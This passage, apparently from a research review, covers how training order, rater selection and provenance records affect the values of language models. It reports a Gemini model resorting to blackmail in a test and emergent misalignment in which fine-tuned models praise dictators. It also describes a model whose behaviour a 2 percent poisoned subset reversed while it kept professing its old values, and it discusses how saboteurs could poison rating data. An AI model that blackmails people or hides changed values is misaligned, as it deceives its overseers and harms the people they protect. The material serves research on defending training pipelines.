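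The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and readers of Google DeepMind's post asked how much pretraining had contributed by itself. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. If so, the result would provide little evidence of how well the effects of fine-tuning survive stronger training later. Engels and colleagues don't extend their finding to other companies' models.

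Their team's next post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, tests the effect of individual teachers more directly. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied the teacher, the model that had written the answers. Gemini tends to doubt that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in one contrived test. Both traits appeared when the teacher was another Gemini model and mostly did not when it was another company's model. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

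The team then tried to remove the traits. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two teachers' answers mentioned a date. Giving those prompts to a different teacher got rid of the confusion about dates, but deleting them had almost no effect, because the Gemini teacher's remaining answers were enough to pass the trait on. The results were the same for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role-play. This supports vetting teachers before training. A developer who discovers a bad teacher later can't rely on deleting that teacher's worst examples, and would do better to have trusted teachers answer the same prompts. The teachers in this experiment were models, though, and a human teacher's quirks may be harder for a student to pick up from scattered answers.

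### Reversion towards the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a reason to expect the first group's teaching to fade. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, with limited capacity to share among datasets. When new data disturbs the model, their theory predicts that

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it

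is about the same for every dataset. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the vetted group's data, a disturbance therefore damages the fit to the vetted data 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

Two sets of experiments support the idea. In the first, the researchers saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers generated by another. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss (prediction error) than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and some may reflect how predictable each checkpoint's answers were. In the second, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (safe answers, or positive film reviews)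 and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but declined faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The theory gives the advantage to the larger dataset, whether or not it came first, because it treats the model as compressing all its datasets together and has no term for their order. In ordinary training, the pretraining data is both larger and earlier, but in staged widening the vetted group comes early and is small. Its data would therefore have less influence than either the pretraining text or the data from the thousands of people admitted later. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested the effect across the full course of pretraining and alignment.

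*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and finds that the later examples most likely to trigger reversion are those where the aligned model's prediction differs most from the target in the new data. Removing them could protect the first group's teaching from sabotage. But an honest later group would produce the same kind of example wherever it disagreed with the first, so the filter would also remove the corrections that widening is supposed to bring in.

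### Putting values into pretraining

If models drift back towards their pretraining, developers could teach the values during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure, which made up about 1 percent of the text. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The unmodified model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

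Much of the difference remained after both models went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unmodified model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the model trained on the documents did so 9 percent of the time. Introducing the documents at the start of pretraining gained little, however. In a comparison of timings after the same later training, a model trained on them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 percent of the time. A model trained on them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, with about a tenth as many documents, chose badly 15.2 percent of the time. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so that two-point gap could be chance.

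*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* includes a comparison that looks more like widening. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text screened as safe, then added harmful material that a model had rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. They added this material at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that began on safe text and widened partway were the safest after pretraining, and the model that never widened was the least safe. After further harmless training on mathematics, the model that widened at 20 percent held up best. When the researchers used a search method that discards text the model flags as harmful, adding the material from the start worked better. Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, but safety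 didn't rise steadily with the amount, so the researchers think timing matters too.

Early data can also make later lessons harder to learn, which is the danger for staged widening if the first group is too narrow. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias and define it as

final error on the target when other data came first − final error when the target came first

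with the same second phase of training in both cases. They first tested small image-recognition networks, some of which began by memorizing random labels. The smallest of these ended up clearly worse at the real task, even though they no longer reproduced the labels they had memorized. In very large networks the difference nearly vanished. A first group's influence could likewise persist after its opinions have stopped showing in the model's answers.

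Harwani and Zheng also trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English. These models predicted English less well than models that had started with English. Greater size alone didn't prevent this, because the larger models also had more data to fit. Part of the gap may come from the amount of English rather than the order of training, since the models that started with English had seen about twice as much of it. The researchers judge, however, that each phase was long enough for learning to level off. Mixing a sample of the later English data into the first phase reduced the harm in every billion-parameter test.

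Other effects of order are narrower. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, ordering text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by an average of about 9 percentage points across models of up to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models did not improve.

### How little late data it takes

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well values taught between pretraining and fine-tuning hold up. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that divides the work fairly regardless of price or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles led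 to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

When 164 of those examples, or 2 percent, were replaced with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, this fell to 13 percent. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect, with a model taught to save money choosing the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. In conversation, the altered charter model still recalled the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making profits about as often as before. Interviewing the model about its values would therefore have missed the change, so a developer would have to watch what it does.

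The 2 percent figure makes the model look more fragile than it was. The other 98 percent of the examples were consistent with both principles, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either. The 2 percent that distinguished between them all favoured the cheapest crew. A vetted first group would be just as vulnerable if later teachers agreed with it on everything except a few cases chosen by a saboteur. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial setting. Baines and colleagues also describe mixed findings elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of such training can survive reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that they tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

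Data used late in training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

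The 2026 paper traces the change to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning and correspond to a kind of character. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without such fine-tuning made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. On this account, the insecure code brings out a character that the model already had from pretraining. A first group that trains the model to behave well may leave that character in place for a later teacher to bring out. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs didn't protect against emergent misalignment.

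A model's earlier state still has some influence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets. It reports that the rate of misalignment depends on both the model and the dataset, and that two models with the same rate can be misaligned in quite different ways.

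In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on sound financial advice, then reckless advice, then sound advice again, and also ran the reverse sequence. Starting with sound advice gave no clear protection. When the sound and reckless answers were matched for length, a model corrected with sound advice could also go wrong again. In the initial runs, where the sound answers were much longer, the misaligned model had seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound advice and to resist a second round of reckless advice. Matching the lengths removed most of that rapid recovery. The sequence of sound, reckless and sound advice is close to a staged test with a hostile second group, but the study used one model and one main subject.

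### Why these results can all hold

The experiments differ most in how much the new data contradicts the old. Standard preference datasets rarely contrast opposing opinions, so training on them leaves a model's opinions mostly as they were after supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs contain opposing opinions for every prompt, and DPO on them changed the model's opinions substantially. A first group's values may therefore seem durable for several stages simply because no later teacher has contradicted them. To find out whether those values would last, a developer has to train the model on feedback from teachers who disagree with them.

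The amount of data matters mainly when the datasets are similar in kind. Ji and colleagues explain why a large dataset outweighs a small one, but in the trading experiment 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens. Those tokens were mostly documents about dispatchers, while the 164 examples showed the model doing the task. When Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of two rules in the documents with descriptions, the model learned those rules less well. The first group's teaching should last longer if it includes worked decisions in the situations the model will face, as well as general principles.

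Training method matters because supervised fine-tuning usually doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its earlier version. It pushes the model towards whatever answers the data contains, which helps explain both the fast shifts in *Value Drifts* and the damage done by training on insecure code. PPO can only strengthen answers that the model itself produces. If a model opposes immigration in one answer out of 1,000, PPO will seldom have such an answer to reward, whereas DPO's training data includes one with every prompt. So a hostile teacher who writes example answers is more dangerous than one who only rates the model's own.

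Finally, results depend on which model is the reference. If the developer updates the reference after every stage, the penalty at each stage covers only the change made in that stage. Ten stages that each change the log-odds of an answer by 1 in the same direction can change them by 10 in total, although no single change looks large. If the developer keeps the first group's model as the reference throughout, the penalty at later stages covers the total change from that model. This protects better against gradual sabotage, but it also makes it harder for the public to correct the first group.

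### An experiment that would test staging directly

None of these studies holds the teachers and their data fixed while changing only the order. A direct test would start with a vetted group and a broad group, who would answer the same prompts and compare responses to them. The developer would then train copies of one model on this fixed data in three orders: vetted group first (staged), all together (shuffled), and broad group first (reversed). Every copy would train on each example the same number of times. Harwani and Zheng's design is a useful template, except that their two conditions contained different amounts of the target data.

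Each stage should also have the same learning-rate schedule, because learning rates usually fall during training, which gives the last group less influence. The two groups' answers should match in length, given Rao and colleagues' experience. The test should run once with equal amounts of data from each group and once with the unequal amounts that a real project would have, because Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that a different group will prevail in each case. It should also test supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization separately, and use models of several sizes and enough random seeds to distinguish an effect of order from chance.

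The first score would be fit with each group, meaning how often the model agrees with that group's judgments on new prompts. For a group g, the effect of order is

fit with g when staged − fit with g when reversed

A positive number for the vetted group would mean going first gives it lasting influence, and a negative number would mean the last teachers have more influence. The researchers should report prompts on which the groups disagree separately, since agreement elsewhere would hide the effect. If the model fits the broad group less well under staging than under shuffling, that would be a warning of narrowing.

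The second score would measure robustness. The researchers would repeat each run with a small share of the broad group's data replaced by sabotage, perhaps 2 percent as in the trading experiment, and measure how much the model's behaviour changed. They would also give each finished model the same extra training on harmless material such as mathematics, and then on a small amount of harmful material, to see which order is most robust. The tests should include tasks where the model must act, because the charter model's behaviour changed without any sign of it in conversation.

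A classifier that reads a model's internal activity could also show whether a staged model keeps a trace of who taught it first, even if its answers match those of the shuffled model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a simple classifier of this kind identified whether material came from the first or the last of six training stages with about 85 percent accuracy in one setup. When the researchers mixed all six stages from the start, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

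A university laboratory could afford the computing, since Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on four to eight graphics processors at a time. Collecting judgments from two real groups would cost more. If staged training resisted sabotage better than shuffled training and fitted the broad group about as well, that would justify its extra complexity. If the reversed order did better, developers should put their most trusted teachers last. If order made no difference, the case for staging would rest on being able to inspect the model between groups.

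## Choosing the first teachers

The first group's influence can outlast its stage of training, at least until later teachers contradict it, so a developer has good reason to choose the group carefully. A good first step is to decide what the group is meant to teach, because a test that finds good teachers of medicine may exclude good teachers of tact.

### What the group is trusted to teach

Coyne's three roles for raters (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority) call for different people. A question about drug interactions needs someone who knows pharmacology. No one has comparable expertise on whether a chatbot should be blunt with a grieving user, and a pharmacologist's answer to that question deserves no extra weight. A developer that hires doctors to teach medicine will also get their opinions on euthanasia unless it gives those questions to other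 people.

| Group | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | They catch errors that other people miss | They cost a lot, and their expertise rarely extends to values |
| Trained contractors | They can do a great deal of work to a common standard | They follow the developer's instructions and may not care how the model turns out |
| Company staff | The developer knows them and can talk to them every day | They share an employer, a culture and an interest in the product |
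| Random sample of the public | It has the best claim to represent the people the model affects | Some members will be careless or uninformed, and vetting makes the sample less random |

Staff usually teach the model even when they rate none of its outputs, because they write the instructions for the people who do. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the model learned their own preferences as well as their contractors', since they wrote the guidelines and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed this priority for the final evaluation. The finished model also hedged too much,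 and they suspect this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. A different group of forty contractors might well have taught the same habit if given the same instruction.

### How many people

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who work full time. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, also prefer a few well-chosen people who each label a lot of material. The cost is that a small group can miss a view entirely. If a share s of the population holds the view and the developer picks n people at random, the chance that none of them holds it is

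(1 − s)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the public holds a view, a random group of 40 people has a 13 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. But recruitment is rarely random. Suppose the view is most common among people who read little English, and hiring through an English-language website cuts its share among candidates to 1 percent. A group of 40 hired through the website then has a 67 percent chance of missing the view. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes 59 people with random recruitment and 299 with the website, so it may be cheaper to recruit more widely than to hire more people from the same website.

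Including someone who holds a minority view doesn't give that view much influence. If 5 percent of people hold it, a random group of 40 would include two of them on average, and they would supply 5 percent of the comparisons. Where they disagree with everyone else, a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons would score the majority's answer about 2.9 points higher than theirs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving members of a minority more weight when a text disproportionately affects them.

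The same formula applies to saboteurs. If 1 percent of the people who pass vetting are saboteurs, a group of 40 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 299 has a 95 percent chance. If everyone does the same amount of work, saboteurs supply an average of 1 percent of the data in either group, but a single saboteur supplies 2.5 percent of the small group's data and only 0.3 percent of the large group's. In Baines and colleagues' trading experiment, 2 percent of the examples were enough to reverse the model's behaviour, although none of the other examples opposed them. A small group is therefore safer only if its size lets the developer vet each member better.

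### How laboratories recruit

Developers publish little about whom they hire. *Decoding Alignment* found no description of OpenAI's hiring in its model documentation after the InstructGPT paper. For its 2022 work, Anthropic mainly used American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It selected the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. It also let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. Google says it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain data projects, but it is unclear whether those projects include collecting the comparisons that train its models.

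Most of the detail about current practice comes from journalists. Much of the hiring goes through intermediaries such as Mercor, which pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows one of these contractors, a former content marketer who goes by the name Katya. An AI interviewer asked about her résumé, and Mercor then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for a good answer. Nobody told her the purpose of the project or whose model it was for.

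Managers paused that project two days after she started and later cancelled it. The training call for her next project began 45 minutes after the offer, on a Sunday evening. She was soon judging whether a chatbot's tone suited users who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Mercor had checked her identity and background, but she describes no test of how she weighs honesty against kindness, or of whether she knew what people in those countries consider polite.

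OpenAI also hires specialists. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes contractors who write tasks based on real work in fields such as animal husbandry and aviation. The project, called Stagecraft, pays 3,000 to 4,000 people at least $50 an hour through a company named Handshake AI, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Two reviewers at Handshake and a third at OpenAI check every submission. This process works well for catching factual errors, such as a mistake about how to fly a plane, but less well when reviewers and contributors have different values.

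Other projects are closer to teaching values. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) adds that they rate answers partly on whether the answers flatter the user or make ChatGPT seem human. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has confirmed it also uses human review. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli) reproduces a Guardian report that Google contracts thousands of raters through GlobalLogic and has also used Accenture and Appen. None of these accounts describes the reviewers as a random sample of the public.

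Many of these workers need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some resent the work. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Employers dismissed others after discovering that they had used AI to do the work. If a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answers, the new model learns from the chatbot instead of the contractor, and Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini suggest that it could pick up the chatbot's quirks. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable in their instructions, and must instead judge the overall pattern of a person's work.

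### How OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors

The InstructGPT team measured how often candidates agreed with its own researchers when flagging text that might provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental text, and when ranking a model's answers by quality. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The team used this last question to get a broad range of people, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. It looked for about 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 on the replies, but made the final choice by judgment. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

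Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it had not learned from. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the choices of the held-out group, and 72.4 percent of the choices of the people they had learned from. So the models had learned something the contractors shared, not just individual quirks. But all the contractors had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. The result is also weak evidence about values, because only about 1 percent of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment.

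The researchers also hired people from the same suppliers without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened contractors did. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since people with different values can all prefer a model that does what they ask. The unscreened people agreed with one another more often than the screened contractors did (77.3 percent against 72.6 percent), so the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group.

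### Starting with experts

Hagendorff and Fabi propose a procedure that resembles staged widening, although they designed it for rating summaries and didn't test it. The developer first selects experts, then refines the rating criteria and training until the experts agree with one another well enough. Their ratings become the baseline, and a small group of other raters then labels some of the summaries. If these raters agree with the experts less than the experts agree among themselves, the developer gives them help, such as a model that explains technical terms or one that points out flaws in a summary. The developer recruits more people only when the small group does well enough.

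Each rater would start with practice summaries chosen for their difficulty, get feedback after each one, and have to rate at least ten adequately before beginning the real work. On a six-point scale, a rating within one point of the experts' would be adequate. During the real work, the developer would mix in summaries that experts had already rated, check for people who answer too fast to have read the text, and exclude the data of anyone whose ratings differ too much from the experts'.

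This procedure stages recruitment more than training, since it checks the raters before they contribute but doesn't test the model between groups. It also depends on having a baseline worth matching. Two people who disagree about a summary can go back to the original text, but people who disagree about abortion have nothing similar to consult. Experts in ethics could explain the arguments on each side, but requiring raters to match their verdicts would make the experts' opinions the standard.

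### How much agreement is enough

Developers commonly screen raters by their agreement with one another and with experts, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Hagendorff and Fabi don't say what level of agreement experts should reach, and past results suggest it can't be very high. They cite two summarization projects in which researchers agreed with one another 60 percent and 73 percent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) describes the second project, where hired raters agreed with researchers nearly as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers reached 95 percent after discussion, but Hagendorff and Fabi distrust that figure because people in groups tend to conform.

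An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing why people disagree. Suppose every question has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability a. Two raters who make their mistakes independently will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Two raters with the same values would agree 73 percent of the time if each answered correctly 84 percent of the time. Agreement would also be 73 percent if nobody made mistakes but raters split 84 to 16 on every question because their values differed. Asking people the same question twice separates the two cases, because raters who make mistakes would repeat their earlier answers only 73 percent of the time, while raters who don't would always repeat theirs.

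For their position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had scored the same or very similar material twice on a 100-point scale. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 36 percent of 673 pairs were. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20 percent unless a few people with many consistent pairs pull the total down.

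One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0, although only the wording differed. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had scored identical material inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. However, ratings of PluriHarms requests that meant the same thing were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, so most were fairly stable. The researchers also accept that many of the judgments used to train models probably reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better than the other.

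People can change their answers to moral questions without being careless. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) followed more than 400 people who answered moral questions in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with some scenarios repeated. Some people changed how they decided, for example by taking fewer factors into account. Models trained on less stable participants' answers became less accurate at predicting them over time. When a candidate changes an answer, developers should ask why, since someone who has thought harder about a question may be a better teacher.

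These results favour different standards for different questions. Candidates can fairly be required to agree with experts where the answer can be checked, and to be consistent with themselves on most other questions. On contested questions, a developer who wants more than one view in the group shouldn't require candidates to agree with anyone else. The test also has to be long enough. If the pass mark is 75 percent, a candidate whose true rate of agreement is 70 percent passes 42 percent of the time with 20 questions and about 16 percent of the time with 100.

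### When a test of care becomes a test of opinion

A developer can screen candidates for care and competence by checking whether they read closely, understand the task and apply the criteria consistently. Checking whether they reach the conclusions the developer likes is screening for opinion. When a test includes contested questions, an agreement score measures both.

Suppose a fifth of the questions on a screening test are contested. A careful candidate whose values are opposite to the researchers' matches their answers on 90 percent of the clear questions but only 10 percent of the contested ones, for an expected score of 74 percent. A less careful candidate who shares the researchers' values matches them on 78 percent of both kinds, for an expected score of 78 percent. With a pass mark of 75 percent, the developer would tend to reject the careful candidate and hire the less careful one.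 If the test included only the clear questions, the careful candidate's expected score would be 90 percent and the other's would still be 78 percent.

Leaving out contested questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because careful raters can hold different opinions from careless ones. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing raters, but the detailed results give it as the gap between the halves. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by only about half as much. Part of the gap may also come from the scale, since a person who rates almost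 everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Whatever the cause, a first group selected for consistency could be stricter about harm than the pool it was drawn from, even if nobody asked candidates about their views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether selecting for consistency produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't use those traits in place of a retest.

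To find out whether a test selects people for their opinions, the developer can ask all candidates some contested questions, leave the answers out of the score, and compare those who passed with those who failed. If 30 percent of candidates hold a view but only 15 percent of those who pass do, the developer can invite more of the passing candidates who hold it. This restores the balance without lowering the standard of care, if enough of them passed.

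Some screening for opinion is deliberate and reasonable. Few developers would want a first teacher who approves of fraud or cruelty, even one who applied the criteria consistently. InstructGPT's test of flagging sensitive text probably measured both attentiveness and attitudes, because it compared candidates' answers with the researchers' own labels. A developer who intends to exclude people for their opinions should list the disqualifying opinions before testing anybody, so that others can object to the list.

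## Recording who taught what

Vetting the first teachers is of little use if the developer can't later tell their judgments from other people's. A source record stores who produced a piece of training data, when, and under what instructions. Without it, a developer can't give one group's comparisons more weight, train a model on them alone to see what it learns, or remove a bad teacher's work.

Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on held-out contractors, and Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent raters. Both relied on data that linked each judgment to the person who made it. A developer can't reconstruct these links afterwards, because two people who prefer the same answer leave identical data, so the records have to start with the first group.

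### A record for one comparison

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a dying relative about a family quarrel, and a rater prefers the gentler of two replies. Training needs only the prompt, the two replies and the rater's choice. The table uses invented entries to show what else a developer could store with them.

| Field | Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher identifier | T-0417 | Finding, retesting, weighting or removing all of one person's judgments |
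| Stage | 2 | Returning to the model as it was before this group joined |
| Recruitment route | Association of hospice workers | Checking whether people recruited in one way judge differently |
| Instructions shown | Guidelines, version 3.2 | Separating the rater's opinion from the developer's |
| Date and time | 14 May 2026, 21:40 | Noticing rushed work or a sudden change in someone's ratings |
| Model version | Stage 1 model, second checkpoint | Knowing which model wrote the replies, and so who had already influenced them |
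| AI assistance | None declared | Tracing judgments that came partly from a chatbot |
| Consent | Training and audits, no publication | Keeping to the uses the rater agreed to |

The instructions each rater followed are easy to leave out of the record. OpenAI changed the priorities it gave InstructGPT's contractors before the final evaluation. Without the version number, a contractor who followed both sets of instructions would look inconsistent. The entry for AI assistance is the least reliable because it depends on the rater's honesty. Consent also means little if the rater, like the Mercor contractor, doesn't know whose model the work is for.

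### What developers publish and what the rules require

Public documents contain very little information about who taught a model what. *Decoding Alignment* graded the documentation of six model families, from five companies, on ten questions about their values and data. Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama contained detailed answers, and later ones had much less or nothing. OpenAI was the only company to publish its full instructions to raters, and Anthropic was the only one to release the comparisons behind one of the six families. The most recent documents, from 2025, often don't mention whether the developer used human judgments at all. For half of the families, no document identifies the people who chose the objectives, even though they had the most influence on what the model was taught. However, a survey of public documents can't show what companies record privately.

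Outsiders have tried to fill some of the gaps. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit in which legal and AI experts traced the licences and sources of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 collections. The researchers also built a tool that produces a summary card for each dataset, which helps developers decide whether to use it, but staged widening needs a record for each judgment.

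The most specific advice on keeping records comes from security agencies. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency produced with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, which allows new entries but no silent edits to old ones. It also recommends digital signatures for data used in alignment and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and says that whoever revises the data should sign the revision. If an employee later reversed 164 comparisons, the number of examples it took to change the model in the trading experiment, the stored data would no longer match its signature. But a signature proves only who submitted a judgment and that nobody has altered it since, so a saboteur's original rating would also pass the check.

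European law requires some disclosure, but little about human teachers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment. If another AI model produced training data or feedback, the company must name that model if it is on the market. Data labelled by people falls under "other sources", which the company describes briefly in its own words. The company doesn't have to say how many raters it used, how it recruited them or what instructions they saw, so it could probably comply without revealing that it had widened the group of raters in stages.

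The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that adds new teachers after releasing a model may have to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly.

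### Showing the model where its data came from

Developers can also put part of the record into the training text as a tag, so that the model can learn which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models do this without instruction. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on invented names for famous people. Some examples began with one of two random strings, which served as tags, and then linked a name to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Other examples were questions and answers about xyz. Links with the first tag always agreed with the answers (for example, that xyz had been a queen), and links with the second tag never did.

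In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new links, all of them correct. It later answered questions about the new names better when the link had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could have learned the difference only in the first stage. A developer would want a similar result from staged widening, where experience with known sources affects how the model learns from later data. The effect was small. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, but weakened when the model processed more examples before each update.

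Other results from the same experiments are less encouraging. When the reliable tag was correct only 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false links with that tag more than true links with the other one. A saboteur who got into a trusted group would likewise benefit from the group's reliability. When the researchers asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better on links with a tag it had never seen than on links with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages, but it suggests a model may not be cautious about newcomers. The experiments also used facts, which the answers could confirm or contradict. If the first group's judgments replaced those answers, the model could learn to treat people who disagree with that group as unreliable.

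Researchers have since tagged ordinary pretraining text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text. The addresses are left out for the last 10 percent of training so that the model also learns to work without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses performed as well as one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tests more detailed labels and also places them after the document, where the model has to predict them from the text.

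The first of these studies also used scrambled addresses, and the researchers concluded that the tags help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. If so, a random code for each group of teachers might work as well as a description, and the training data would need no names. The researchers could also steer the finished model by putting a suitable address in the prompt. Similarly, a developer might get answers closer to the first group's views by adding that group's tag to every conversation, no matter how many people had joined later.

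Training with tags can also make a model worse at working out the context from a little text. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that tagged training helped with long prompts but not with short ones. Chat users often write short messages without tags. None of these studies tagged human judgments by who made them, so their relevance to values is still a guess.

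*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a related idea, which is to give every document an identifier and train the model to cite the right one with its answer. This method suits a fact found in one document better than it suits a value, which may come from thousands of comparisons.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

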